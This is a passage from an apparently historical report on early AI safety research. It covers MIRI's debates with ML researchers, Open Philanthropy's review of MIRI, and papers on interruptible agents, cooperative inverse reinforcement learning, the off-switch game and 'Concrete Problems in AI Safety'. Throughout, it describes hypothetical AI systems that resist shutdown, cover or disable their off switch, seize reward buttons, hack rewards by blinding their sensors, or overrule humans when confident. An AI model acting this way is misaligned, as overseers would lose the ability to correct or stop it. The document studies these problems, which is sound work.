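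Amodei also suggested wiping the system's memory between steps, so that it could not slowly manipulate its user. Google Maps works a little like this, because it can calculate a new route from wherever the user is. Yudkowsky objected that the parts of a complicated plan have to fit together. He argued that if a system can design an aeroplane's wing, forget everything and still design a matching body, then whatever led it to manipulate its user the first time will lead it to do so again.

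Both men came to see transparency as the central question. Yudkowsky said that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because AI systems were easier to understand. He didn't expect this, because AI researchers had usually found something that worked first and tried to understand it afterwards. Steinhardt thought that getting a system to work and understanding it went together, since nobody can debug a system without some idea of what it is doing. He also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that decision trees, which classify things through a series of yes-or-no tests, were easy to understand, because each test can involve a complicated combination of measurements that a person can't interpret.

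Yudkowsky was wrong about the order, because companies have since built question-answering systems that handle ordinary English without first building an AI that shares human values. He was closer to the truth about inspection, since researchers can still understand only part of what happens inside a large network. The dispute over goals is harder to judge because companies soon trained the same models to carry out long tasks as well as answer questions.

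### How to interest academics

Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem because it is important. He believed that if something else got them interested in AI safety, their ordinary research skills would be enough for them to work on it. He considered the problem far too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky and wanted AI safety to become a field like string theory.

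Yudkowsky thought people also lacked other skills, and said they kept inventing ways to make AI safe without asking, as a computer security expert would, how their ideas might fail. Amodei said this was circular, because hardly anyone had worked on the subject seriously enough to be judged by it. Steinhardt thought MIRI should ignore the quality of a newcomer's proposals for at least the first 100 hours and look at more general skills. He added that it would be just as silly to judge Yudkowsky by how well he could program an ML algorithm, a skill Yudkowsky had never spent time learning.

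Amodei advised MIRI to describe its problems in plain English and let academics turn them into mathematics. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to do 50 to 80 per cent of the work on a problem before anyone else would take it up. In the transcript, Steinhardt tells Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's approach would attract more people, because most of the work for a paper would already be done. The published summary nevertheless puts Steinhardt on Amodei's side.

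The need for precise problems also explains MIRI's interest in Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky said that the difficulty the theorem posed for self-modifying AI might never arise in practice, and that he valued the problem because it was clear enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and had still thought that MIRI considered solving it a necessary step.

Near the end, they tried to formulate the problem of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Steinhardt proposed a program that regularly reads a 0 or a 1 and must stop soon after reading a 1. Yudkowsky said that this avoided the difficulty. An AI that wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks will build a shorter one if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to put its hand over the button. Steinhardt agreed, but thought this version of the problem depended on several others that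 researchers should solve first. He was "much more excited" about how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn goals it did not yet know. Steinhardt tended to look for the next problem he could make progress on, probably in part because of his training, whereas Yudkowsky worked backwards from the finished machine.

Steinhardt returned to the subject in a conversation with Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. Muehlhauser blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what researchers already believed and MIRI's conclusions. He had met AI researchers who said human-level AI was 300 years away but turned out never to have thought about it. Steinhardt thought cultural distance was the bigger obstacle. He would start with the harm that badly engineered software already causes, point out that people increasingly rely on it, and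 ask how to prevent unacceptable errors. Muehlhauser had drafted something similar under the name "trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people feared it would draw researchers into work of little value.

Steinhardt also said Yudkowsky's writing was good at winning converts but less suited to sceptical researchers. He disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website and did not expect decision theory to matter for safety. He would rather have seen work on turning vague wishes about a program into exact requirements, on more flexible ways to verify software, and on tools that help people understand what a model has learned. He said he rejected several of MIRI's views but still thought "the problem is really important". He expressed concern more clearly here than in October, so he can be firmly counted as a member of the AI safety community from January 2014 at the latest.

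By 2016 ML researchers had become easier to engage on AI safety. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as MIRI's director, said in a public question session that October that several AI researchers had long agreed with the concerns but had only recently felt comfortable saying so (MIRI, 2016). He suggested that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei and Steinhardt had helped to write, might mark the turning point. That supports Amodei and Steinhardt's advice about presentation, though Soares also credited FLI's 2015 conference.

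### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Amodei and Steinhardt soon had some influence over funding as scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was managing director. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Amodei helped programme officer Howie Lempel review first-round applications for FLI's 2015 grants. They found more promising proposals than the available money could pay for. Open Philanthropy later judged Amodei's part in the review panel valuable, and thought it possible but unlikely that he had prevented funding for projects that would have harmed the field.

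The advisers' best-documented task was a 2016 review of MIRI. MIRI chose five recent results and, at Open Philanthropy's request, gave some preference to work by its newer staff. For each of the first four results, two of four advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano) and one or two outside academics read the work in detail. The fifth was not yet written up, so MIRI presented it to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer who also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research programme. The advisers and Open Philanthropy staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

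Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its theoretical programme had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They thought the reviewed papers were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Inside and outside reviewers mostly found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper that got a theorem-proving program to reason about a version of itself. The paper's outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it.

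Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It made the grant partly because it was unsure of its own verdict, and partly because MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values long before most people paid attention to it. It also wanted some researchers to keep looking for ways standard approaches could fail. However, it complained that MIRI's manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid of being associated with it, much as Steinhardt had warned in 2014. According to MIRI (2016), the reduced grant was still its largest yet.

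Amodei, Steinhardt and Karnofsky came to this review having already argued against MIRI's approach three years earlier, and the published decision mainly expressed the judgment of three people, including Karnofsky. The outside academics were a partial check on these earlier views, but Open Philanthropy used them mainly to assess the quality of the work and relied on its own advisers to judge its relevance.

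The three advisers with ML experience were less optimistic than Christiano, whose training was in theory. ML training may have made them more sceptical of MIRI's research, but Christiano had also thought about the subject for longer than they had and had worked with MIRI, so we cannot tell how much each of these differences mattered.

### MIRI's defence of theory

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that people probably would not be able to prove strong claims about it. He said MIRI used logic because it was the best existing tool for describing what a computer program will do.

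One adviser had objected that real AI systems would rely on rules of thumb. Soares answered that a rule of thumb approximates an ideal method, and if the ideal fails when a system reasons about itself, the approximation probably will too. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it is to make a very intelligent AI safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning. He was also more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

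MIRI's newest result, logical induction, is an example of what he had in mind. A distant digit of $\pi$ is already fixed by mathematics, so ordinary probability theory requires an ideal reasoner to give "this digit is 5" a probability of either 0 or 1. A reasoner that has not had time to calculate the digit should give 5 the same probability as 3. MIRI had dealt with parts of this problem in two earlier papers, using one method that respected logical relations between statements and another that learned patterns from past answers. Soares admitted that neither paper was very interesting alone. The methods clashed, and trying to combine them led to logical induction.

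An outside reviewer described MIRI's researchers as smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI chose questions that did not fit well into existing fields because academics were unlikely to work on them. That is a reasonable way for a small nonprofit to choose its work, but it leaves few people qualified to judge it.

### Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems

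Jessica Taylor led MIRI's new ML programme and wrote its agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", with Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. In the October question session, Taylor said they had asked what research they would do if they knew that something like deep learning would produce human-level AI in about 20 years. She considered the resulting problems neglected, and easier to think about because ML systems are concrete. A colleague added that growing interest in safety at OpenAI and Google had made it more useful to build links with ML researchers. Soares attributed the change to new staff with their own ideas, and denied that MIRI had changed its strategy.

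MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk by Taylor, describes six problems:

- A person rewards an AI for writing good stories but can't tell that it has plagiarised them.
- A classifier trained on house cats has to decide whether a lion is a cat.
- An AI imitates people in every way that a less intelligent checker can detect, and differs in ways that the checker can't.
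- A robot that earns rewards for making sandwiches takes the reward button and presses it itself.
- A robot with a 99.9 per cent chance of making a sandwich raises it to 99.9999 per cent by stopping anyone from switching it off.
- An AI produces something that technically counts as a sandwich but is poisonous or microscopic.

Several of these restate the 2013 examples in machine learning terms. The reward button replaces the smiling faces, and the plagiarised story raises the same difficulty as the malaria cure. MIRI had adopted its critics' picture of advanced AI while keeping most of its own worries about it.

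For the problem of the lion, Taylor began with an existing method called "knows what it knows" learning. The classifier receives an example whose correct answer is a probability $y$. It can either give an estimate $\hat{y}$, and fail if $|\hat{y} - y| > \varepsilon$, or decline to answer and request a label from a person. It keeps every model that has fit the data so far and requests a label when their predictions differ. This works for small or simple sets of models, but only if one of them is exactly right, and the real world is too complicated for that.

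Taylor wanted to assume less. Let $Q(f)$ be the probability that the system gives to a possible rule $f$, and $P(f)$ the probability that an ideally informed observer would give it. She required only that, for every rule,

$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k}P(f).$$

The system may misjudge how likely a rule is, but it can't underestimate any rule's probability by more than a factor of $k$. So if the system keeps its own estimate of the expected harm from its choices below $\delta$, the ideal estimate is below $k\delta$. The assumption is less useful the larger $k$ is, and almost worthless when $k$ is huge. Taylor reported promising early results for some simple kinds of learning and said the work was unfinished.

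Open Philanthropy did not review the new programme closely, because MIRI had done little of the work by then. It hoped to like the results better than the theory, but doubted that MIRI had much advantage over ordinary ML researchers in this area. The programme lost most of its team in 2017, before it could settle the matter, and MIRI went back to working mainly on its own theoretical questions. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, partly because of a very favourable review of logical induction by an outside ML researcher.

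## Theoretical papers on intelligence, interruption and human preferences

Researchers outside MIRI also developed theory about idealised agents. Shane Legg, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, who all belong to the strict ML group for 2016, published definitions and theorems between 2007 and 2016. Orseau and the Berkeley group both worked on how to build a machine that lets people switch it off, a problem that Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had left unsolved in 2013.

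### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes an absolute scale of intelligence, meant to cover people, dogs and chess programs alike. An IQ score cannot compare these because it ranks a person against other people. The paper condenses many earlier definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives a formula for it.

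They used the reinforcement learning setting, in which an agent takes actions and receives rewards, and defined the environment as whatever the agent interacts with. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Almost any game or test fits this pattern, because whoever designs the environment decides what earns a reward.

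The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that pay out at most 1 in total.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
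- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favoured the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The rule $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer in an intelligence test.

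Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale because it can do only one thing. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after each observation scores higher, and one that remembers two steps instead of one does better again. AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score, since human brains are specialised for human senses, and wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might compare well with people.

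Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because nobody can calculate $K$. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one would have to run every shorter program and check its output. Some of these programs run forever, and no general method can tell which, so one can keep finding shorter programs without knowing whether the latest is the shortest. Legg and Veness therefore looked for a practical test that approximates the definition in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

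The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because an agent can score well in simple environments and still fail in a complicated one, such as an economy. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the descriptions. Changing the language alters $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

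The formula measures how well an agent obtains whatever its environment rewards. This matters for safety because an agent with a harmful goal can score as high as one with a good goal.

### Legg's thesis on superintelligence

Legg discussed the consequences of superintelligent machines in the last chapter of *Machine super intelligence*, the thesis he defended at USI in 2008. He wrote that the topic was almost taboo among researchers. He argued that if a superintelligent machine ever existed, "the implications for humanity would be immense", so even a small chance of one in the foreseeable future was reason enough to start thinking about it. The chapter ends with the question of whether building intelligent machines is a good idea.

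Legg compared brains with computers to show that the chance was not zero. A brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could use 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much. The wires on a microchip were 20 times thinner than axons, the fibres that connect nerve cells, and carried signals 4 million times faster and at 20 million times the frequency. Legg admitted that some people would dispute the comparison. It is good evidence that physics allows something faster than a brain, but it does not show how to program such a machine or when anyone will.

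The thesis defined "superintelligent" fairly precisely, as describing a machine with a very high $\Upsilon$, and gave a reason to study such machines before they exist. Its theorems concern what these machines could do and don't address how people might control them.

### Robots that learn to avoid interruption

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to keep a learning robot from drawing the wrong lesson when its supervisor has to stop it. In their main example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its owner doesn't want that. Stuart Armstrong worked at FHI and also had a link to MIRI.

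Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for going through the left door and 6 for the right. Half the time, a person at the left door makes it wait there, and it earns nothing. Whether the robot keeps choosing the left door depends on how it learns.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard RL methods. Both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the robot expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each move, which brings a reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$, they shift the old estimate part of the way towards a target. In Q-learning the target is

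$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

and in Sarsa it is

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action the robot actually takes next. The number $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and we can set it to 1 here.

Q-learning bases the value of walking to the left door on the best action available there, which is to go through and earn 10, while Sarsa bases it on what the robot actually does there, going through half the time and waiting the other half.

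| | Left door | Right door | Robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 10 | 6 | Left |
| Sarsa, with interruptions | 5 | 6 | Right |
| Q-learning, with interruptions | 10 | 6 | Left |

Sarsa needs only a small change. It can update its estimate using the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the one the person forced on it.

This depends on how the robot records an interruption. In Orseau and Armstrong's setup, an interruption replaces the action the robot chose, so the robot records that it waited and earned nothing. If it instead recorded that it had tried to go through the door and earned nothing, Q-learning would also give the left door a value of 5.

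"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) proved that Q-learning ends up with the right behaviour if the number of situations is finite and the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. But a robot that someone always stops at a door never finds out what lies beyond it. The proof therefore lets the stop command fail at random, less and less often. Under one allowed schedule, the command fails with probability $c/\log t$ at step $t$. With $c = 1$, about one command in 14 still fails after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes failures rarer but slows down learning. The failures are a serious drawback in practice because they are most frequent at the start, when the robot is least competent.

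Orseau and Armstrong also showed that an agent can behave worse if it takes interruptions fully into account. In one small example, such an agent stays where nobody interrupts it and earns a reward of 0.9 at every step, although it could earn 1 by going where people want it. They then proved that even an ideal agent that no real computer could run can be safely interruptible if its environment is computable and deterministic. They offered this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

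In *New paper: Safely interruptible agents* (2016), MIRI welcomed the result as a new angle on "corrigibility", its word for an AI's willingness to let people correct it. The result has two limits. First, Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had already given the robot the right reward, although choosing that reward was the problem that worried MIRI most. Second, a Q-learning agent does not resist interruptions because it ignores them, so it also does not prepare for them, for instance by avoiding jobs that are dangerous to leave half done. Everitt and colleagues call this approach "ignorance", since the agent behaves as if it will always be free to act optimally.

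### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two faults in using inverse reinforcement learning, the method Steinhardt had described to Yudkowsky, to give robots good goals. A robot that copies a person's preferences might try to get coffee for itself. The standard method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but someone who wants a robot to make coffee would do better to show it where the spare beans are.

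"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats the robot as the human's partner rather than a passive observer. The two play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Each sees the state of the world and the other's actions. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and updates them as it watches the human. Because both gain when the robot understands the reward function, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being told to.

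In their example, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1 - \theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.51 and that the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, because she likes them slightly better. The robot learns only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, takes the average of the remaining values, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. The total value to her is $92 \times 0.51$, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each, and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own work and gains about 4 on the robot's.

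The best way to perform a task can be a poor way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is true in general and tested it in a simulation in which a robot learned to navigate a grid. An expert's route taught the robot where the greatest reward was and little else. A route designed for teaching passed through both rewarding areas, and the robot learned more about the whole grid.

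"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also made its game easier to solve. Games in which several players hold private information are usually far too hard to compute. In this game, only the reward is private, so one can treat the human and the robot as a single decision-maker who is unsure about part of the situation. With 1,000 states of the world and 100 possible rewards, that decision-maker has 100,000 combinations to consider. Such problems are still difficult, but much easier than the general case.

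The best solution requires the human and the robot to agree on their strategies beforehand, which real people and robots can't be relied on to do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also has only one human, and leaves groups of people with competing aims for later work. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot does better when it wrongly assumes the person isn't teaching than when it wrongly assumes the person is. Designers who have to risk one of these mistakes should therefore build the robot that takes people literally.

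### The off-switch game

In 2015 Nate Soares, Armstrong, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would accept shutdown. At best, they could make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, got a better result by making the robot unsure of its goal.

In the game, the robot has thought of an action. It can act at once, without giving anyone the chance to stop it, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human decide. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is.

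Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a human who errs at rate $e$ | $10(1-e)$ | $-20e$ | $8 - 12e$ |

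Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human than by acting at once, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring can be worth twice as much as acting at once, because the human stops the robot only when the action is bad.

Deferring is worth less if the human makes mistakes. At an error rate of $e$, its value is $8 - 12e$, which falls to 4, the value of not deferring, when the human is wrong one time in three. At $e = 1/2$ the human's decision carries no information, and deferring is worth only 2.

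People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and *The Off-Switch Game* allows for this. It assumes that the human lets an action of value $U$ go ahead with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where this $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718… and a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic human. With $\beta = 10$, she wrongly stops the good action about 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is worth about 5.4, so the robot should still do it.

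Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out the case in which the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The gain from deferring, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 R - |\mu|\,C.$$

Here $R$ measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's true value, and $C$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when the human is more discerning. A robot that strongly favours or opposes an action loses more by deferring to someone who overrules it at random.

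### When deference fails

The main published objection is that a robot may stop deferring just when people most need it to. In the example, let $p$ be the probability that the robot gives to the action being bad. As long as $p$ is below one third, so that the robot would otherwise act, it defers only if the human's error rate is below

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

At $p = 0.2$ this gives one in three, as before. At $p = 0.01$ it gives about 2 per cent, and at $p = 0$ the robot overrules anyone who ever makes a mistake. A robot that learns more about people's preferences therefore becomes harder to stop, which is harmless only if it has learned them correctly.

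*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) described scenarios in which a robot has no incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose an action could have a value of −20, but the programmers forget to include that possibility. The robot is then certain that the action is good, and when the human reaches for the switch, it concludes that she is making a mistake. Soares and his colleagues had found similar difficulties in 2015. Carey argued for systems whose obedience to a shutdown command depends on one small module that engineers could verify, rather than on the whole set of starting probabilities. But he also found problems with simple ways to do this.

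*The Off-Switch Game* appeared before Carey's paper, so it could not reply directly, but it had already discussed related issues. It accepted that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer, and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. It also pointed out that a robot that knows exactly what people want may still have a reason to listen to a human who knows some fact about the world that it doesn't. To address robots that are wrongly certain, it advised designers to represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not much use. It left errors in the robot's model to future work.

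This reply gives designers a goal but does not protect anyone if they miss it, which was Carey's point. "The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges as a limitation that the robot in its game can learn about the human's preferences only by deferring. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind obeys shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the robot knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed. Both are hard to meet outside a small game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) shows that philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about what a solution should require. One recent version of the problem requires an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause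 or prevent the press, and otherwise does its job well. The robot in the off-switch game fails the first requirement whenever it is confident enough in its own judgment.

### Learning from inconsistent people

A robot that allows for human error needs some idea of which errors people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), supported by an FLI grant, addresses this problem. People act on false beliefs and give in to temptation, but ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats their behaviour as a direct guide to their preferences.

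Suppose a man walking to a salad bar passes a doughnut shop on the way. He values the salad at 10 and a doughnut at 6, and divides each value by one plus the number of minutes he has to wait. When the doughnut is four minutes away and the salad six, they are worth 1.2 and 1.4 to him, so he heads for the salad. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the salad, still two minutes away, is worth only 3.3, so he eats a doughnut instead.

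A program that assumed the man was consistent would infer that he prefers doughnuts. Evans and his co-authors had their program find the combination of tastes, beliefs and weaknesses that best explains a person's route. If the man takes a long detour around the doughnut shop, for example, he probably wants the salad and knows that he is easily tempted.

This helps only when the program accounts for the right kinds of weakness. A man who eats a doughnut every day may love doughnuts or may regret each one, and it's often impossible to tell which from his route alone. The robot in the off-switch game faces the same problem when it has to decide whether a person who stops it knows something it doesn't or is making a mistake.

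### Training and choice of method

At least seven of the 14 people in the strict middle total for 2016 had written theory about idealised agents by then: Legg, Orseau, Leike, Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Abbeel. They do not fit the division that the 2013 debate suggests, in which ML training separates people who run experiments from people who prove theorems.

Legg did both in the same thesis. One chapter of his USI dissertation tests a new learning rule that Hutter had derived in handwritten notes. Legg programmed it and compared it with Sarsa on a grid of 70 squares where a simulated wind blows the agent off course. Averaged over 500 runs, the new learning rule collected more reward by the end than the best version of Sarsa he could find, though each step took about 1.7 times as long to compute. He and Hutter published these experiments in 2007, so under the report's rule for Hutter's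 students, Legg belongs in the strict group about three years before he co-founded DeepMind. This doesn't change the totals for 2011 and later.

Training may still have influenced which theory people wrote. Orseau and Armstrong proved their main result about Q-learning, a method ML researchers were already using, while MIRI's work on Löb's theorem concerned machines that nobody could yet build. But Armstrong is not in the count, and Legg and Leike, who are, wrote theses about AIXI, which also cannot be built. ML training alone is therefore not enough to predict whether someone would approach AI safety through experiments or proofs.

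## Research agendas and experiments on machine learning systems

Other members of the ML-trained group wanted safety research to use the methods ML researchers worked with every day. In 2015 Jacob Steinhardt wrote an essay on what such research might look like, and Chris Olah helped make pictures of what a neural network responds to. In June 2016 they published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. David Krueger and Nate Soares both linked this research agenda to AI safety's new respectability.

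### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. A designer can give a system the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. If the objective is right but takes too many resources to check often, the system is hard to oversee. A system with the right objective can still do harm while it explores, or when it meets conditions that were missing from its training. The paper illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

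| Problem | What the robot might do | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean | Have an agent move a block past vases that stand in new places every round, and see whether it avoids them without being told to |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | Build simulated worlds in which an agent can distort what it sees, and look for learning methods that still pursue the real goal |
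| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone like a sweet wrapper, because it cannot ask about every object | Train an agent to balance a pole while showing it the reward in only 10 per cent of rounds |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build a set of toy worlds with many kinds of danger that a careful agent could foresee |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked in a factory | Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, and check whether it knows how unreliable it is on noisy or accented speech |

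These experiments were all proposals. The agenda reviews earlier work and suggests where to start, but it reports no results of its own.

To prevent side effects, a designer could penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing things. The simplest is the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the room, $s_i$, and the state in which the robot found it, $s_0$. But this penalty also gives the robot a reason to stop everyone else from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. However, "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, since it might drop the box if it suddenly stopped.

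Another idea was to limit the robot's influence using empowerment, a measure of roughly how many different futures an agent can choose between. This also fails, because a button that cuts the power to a million homes offers only two choices and so adds very little to the robot's empowerment.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) raises the more basic difficulty that, to avoid side effects, an agent has to know how much everything around it matters compared with its task. If so, a designer who uses a general penalty still has to solve the problem that Stuart Russell's group was studying, which is how a machine can learn what people value. Amodei and colleagues were more hopeful because many tasks have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty learned on one task might work on another.

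Reward hacking had already happened in simple systems. In one experiment, an evolutionary program meant to design a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues thought such failures had general causes beyond individual designers' mistakes. One cause is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. A cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

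None of the suggested remedies was complete. A cap on the reward would not stop a robot from shutting its eyes, because it can reach the cap that way. Designers could also plant a weakness as a trip wire and stop any agent that exploited it, but a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere.

For oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that a robot could learn which easily obtained signals predict one that is hard to obtain. If its real reward came from a rare, detailed inspection, the robot might learn that the answer to "Is the room clean?" usually predicts the result, and later that looking for visible dirt does almost as well. It would have no reason to hide a mess under the rug, because the inspection would find it.

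The proposed speech experiment is about calibration. A calibrated system is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. According to the 2015 notes from Open Philanthropy, ML researchers had done much less work on calibration or transparency than on accuracy. One reason was that accuracy can be measured one prediction at a time, while calibration can only be measured across many predictions.

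One standard way to estimate errors in new conditions is to reweight the training data. Suppose 1 per cent of the training recordings have a strong accent, but half of the recordings in the new conditions do. Each accented training recording then gets a weight of 50, and each of the others a weight of about 0.5. The estimate is unreliable because it depends heavily on the few accented recordings. It also assumes that the relation between sounds and words is the same in both settings, which nobody can check without labelled recordings from the new setting.

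### What was new and what critics missed in it

Most of these worries were old. Researchers had written a good deal about safe exploration, and Stuart Armstrong had discussed low-impact agents in 2012. The experiment with distorted vision came from the "delusion box" in Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's theoretical work. "Concrete Problems" restated the worries as failures that an ML researcher could produce in a simulation and measure, and listed them together alongside the relevant technical literature.

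*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) did not require readers to believe in superintelligence. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and thought talk of extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation. They expected the paper's five problems to matter more as systems became more capable.

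Critics thought the list of problems in "Concrete Problems" was too narrow or doubted that its solutions would last. The paper mentions misuse, security, fairness, transparency and economic effects only as related subjects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the list with a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and others, which added AI's wider effects on society and the monitoring of AI systems. This fairly describes what is missing, but Amodei and his co-authors had chosen to write only about accidents.

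The doubt about whether solutions will last is more serious. An essay on the blog foldl.me points out that this kind of research assumes solutions to medium-term problems will still be relevant when much more powerful systems arrive. MIRI's own ML agenda was meant to guard against this. Taylor (2016) considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. Trip wires fail that test, as does another idea from "Concrete Problems", preventing an agent from learning how its reward is calculated. Calibration does better, since knowing when a system is likely to be wrong should be useful however capable it is.

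### Amodei's case for ordinary ML research

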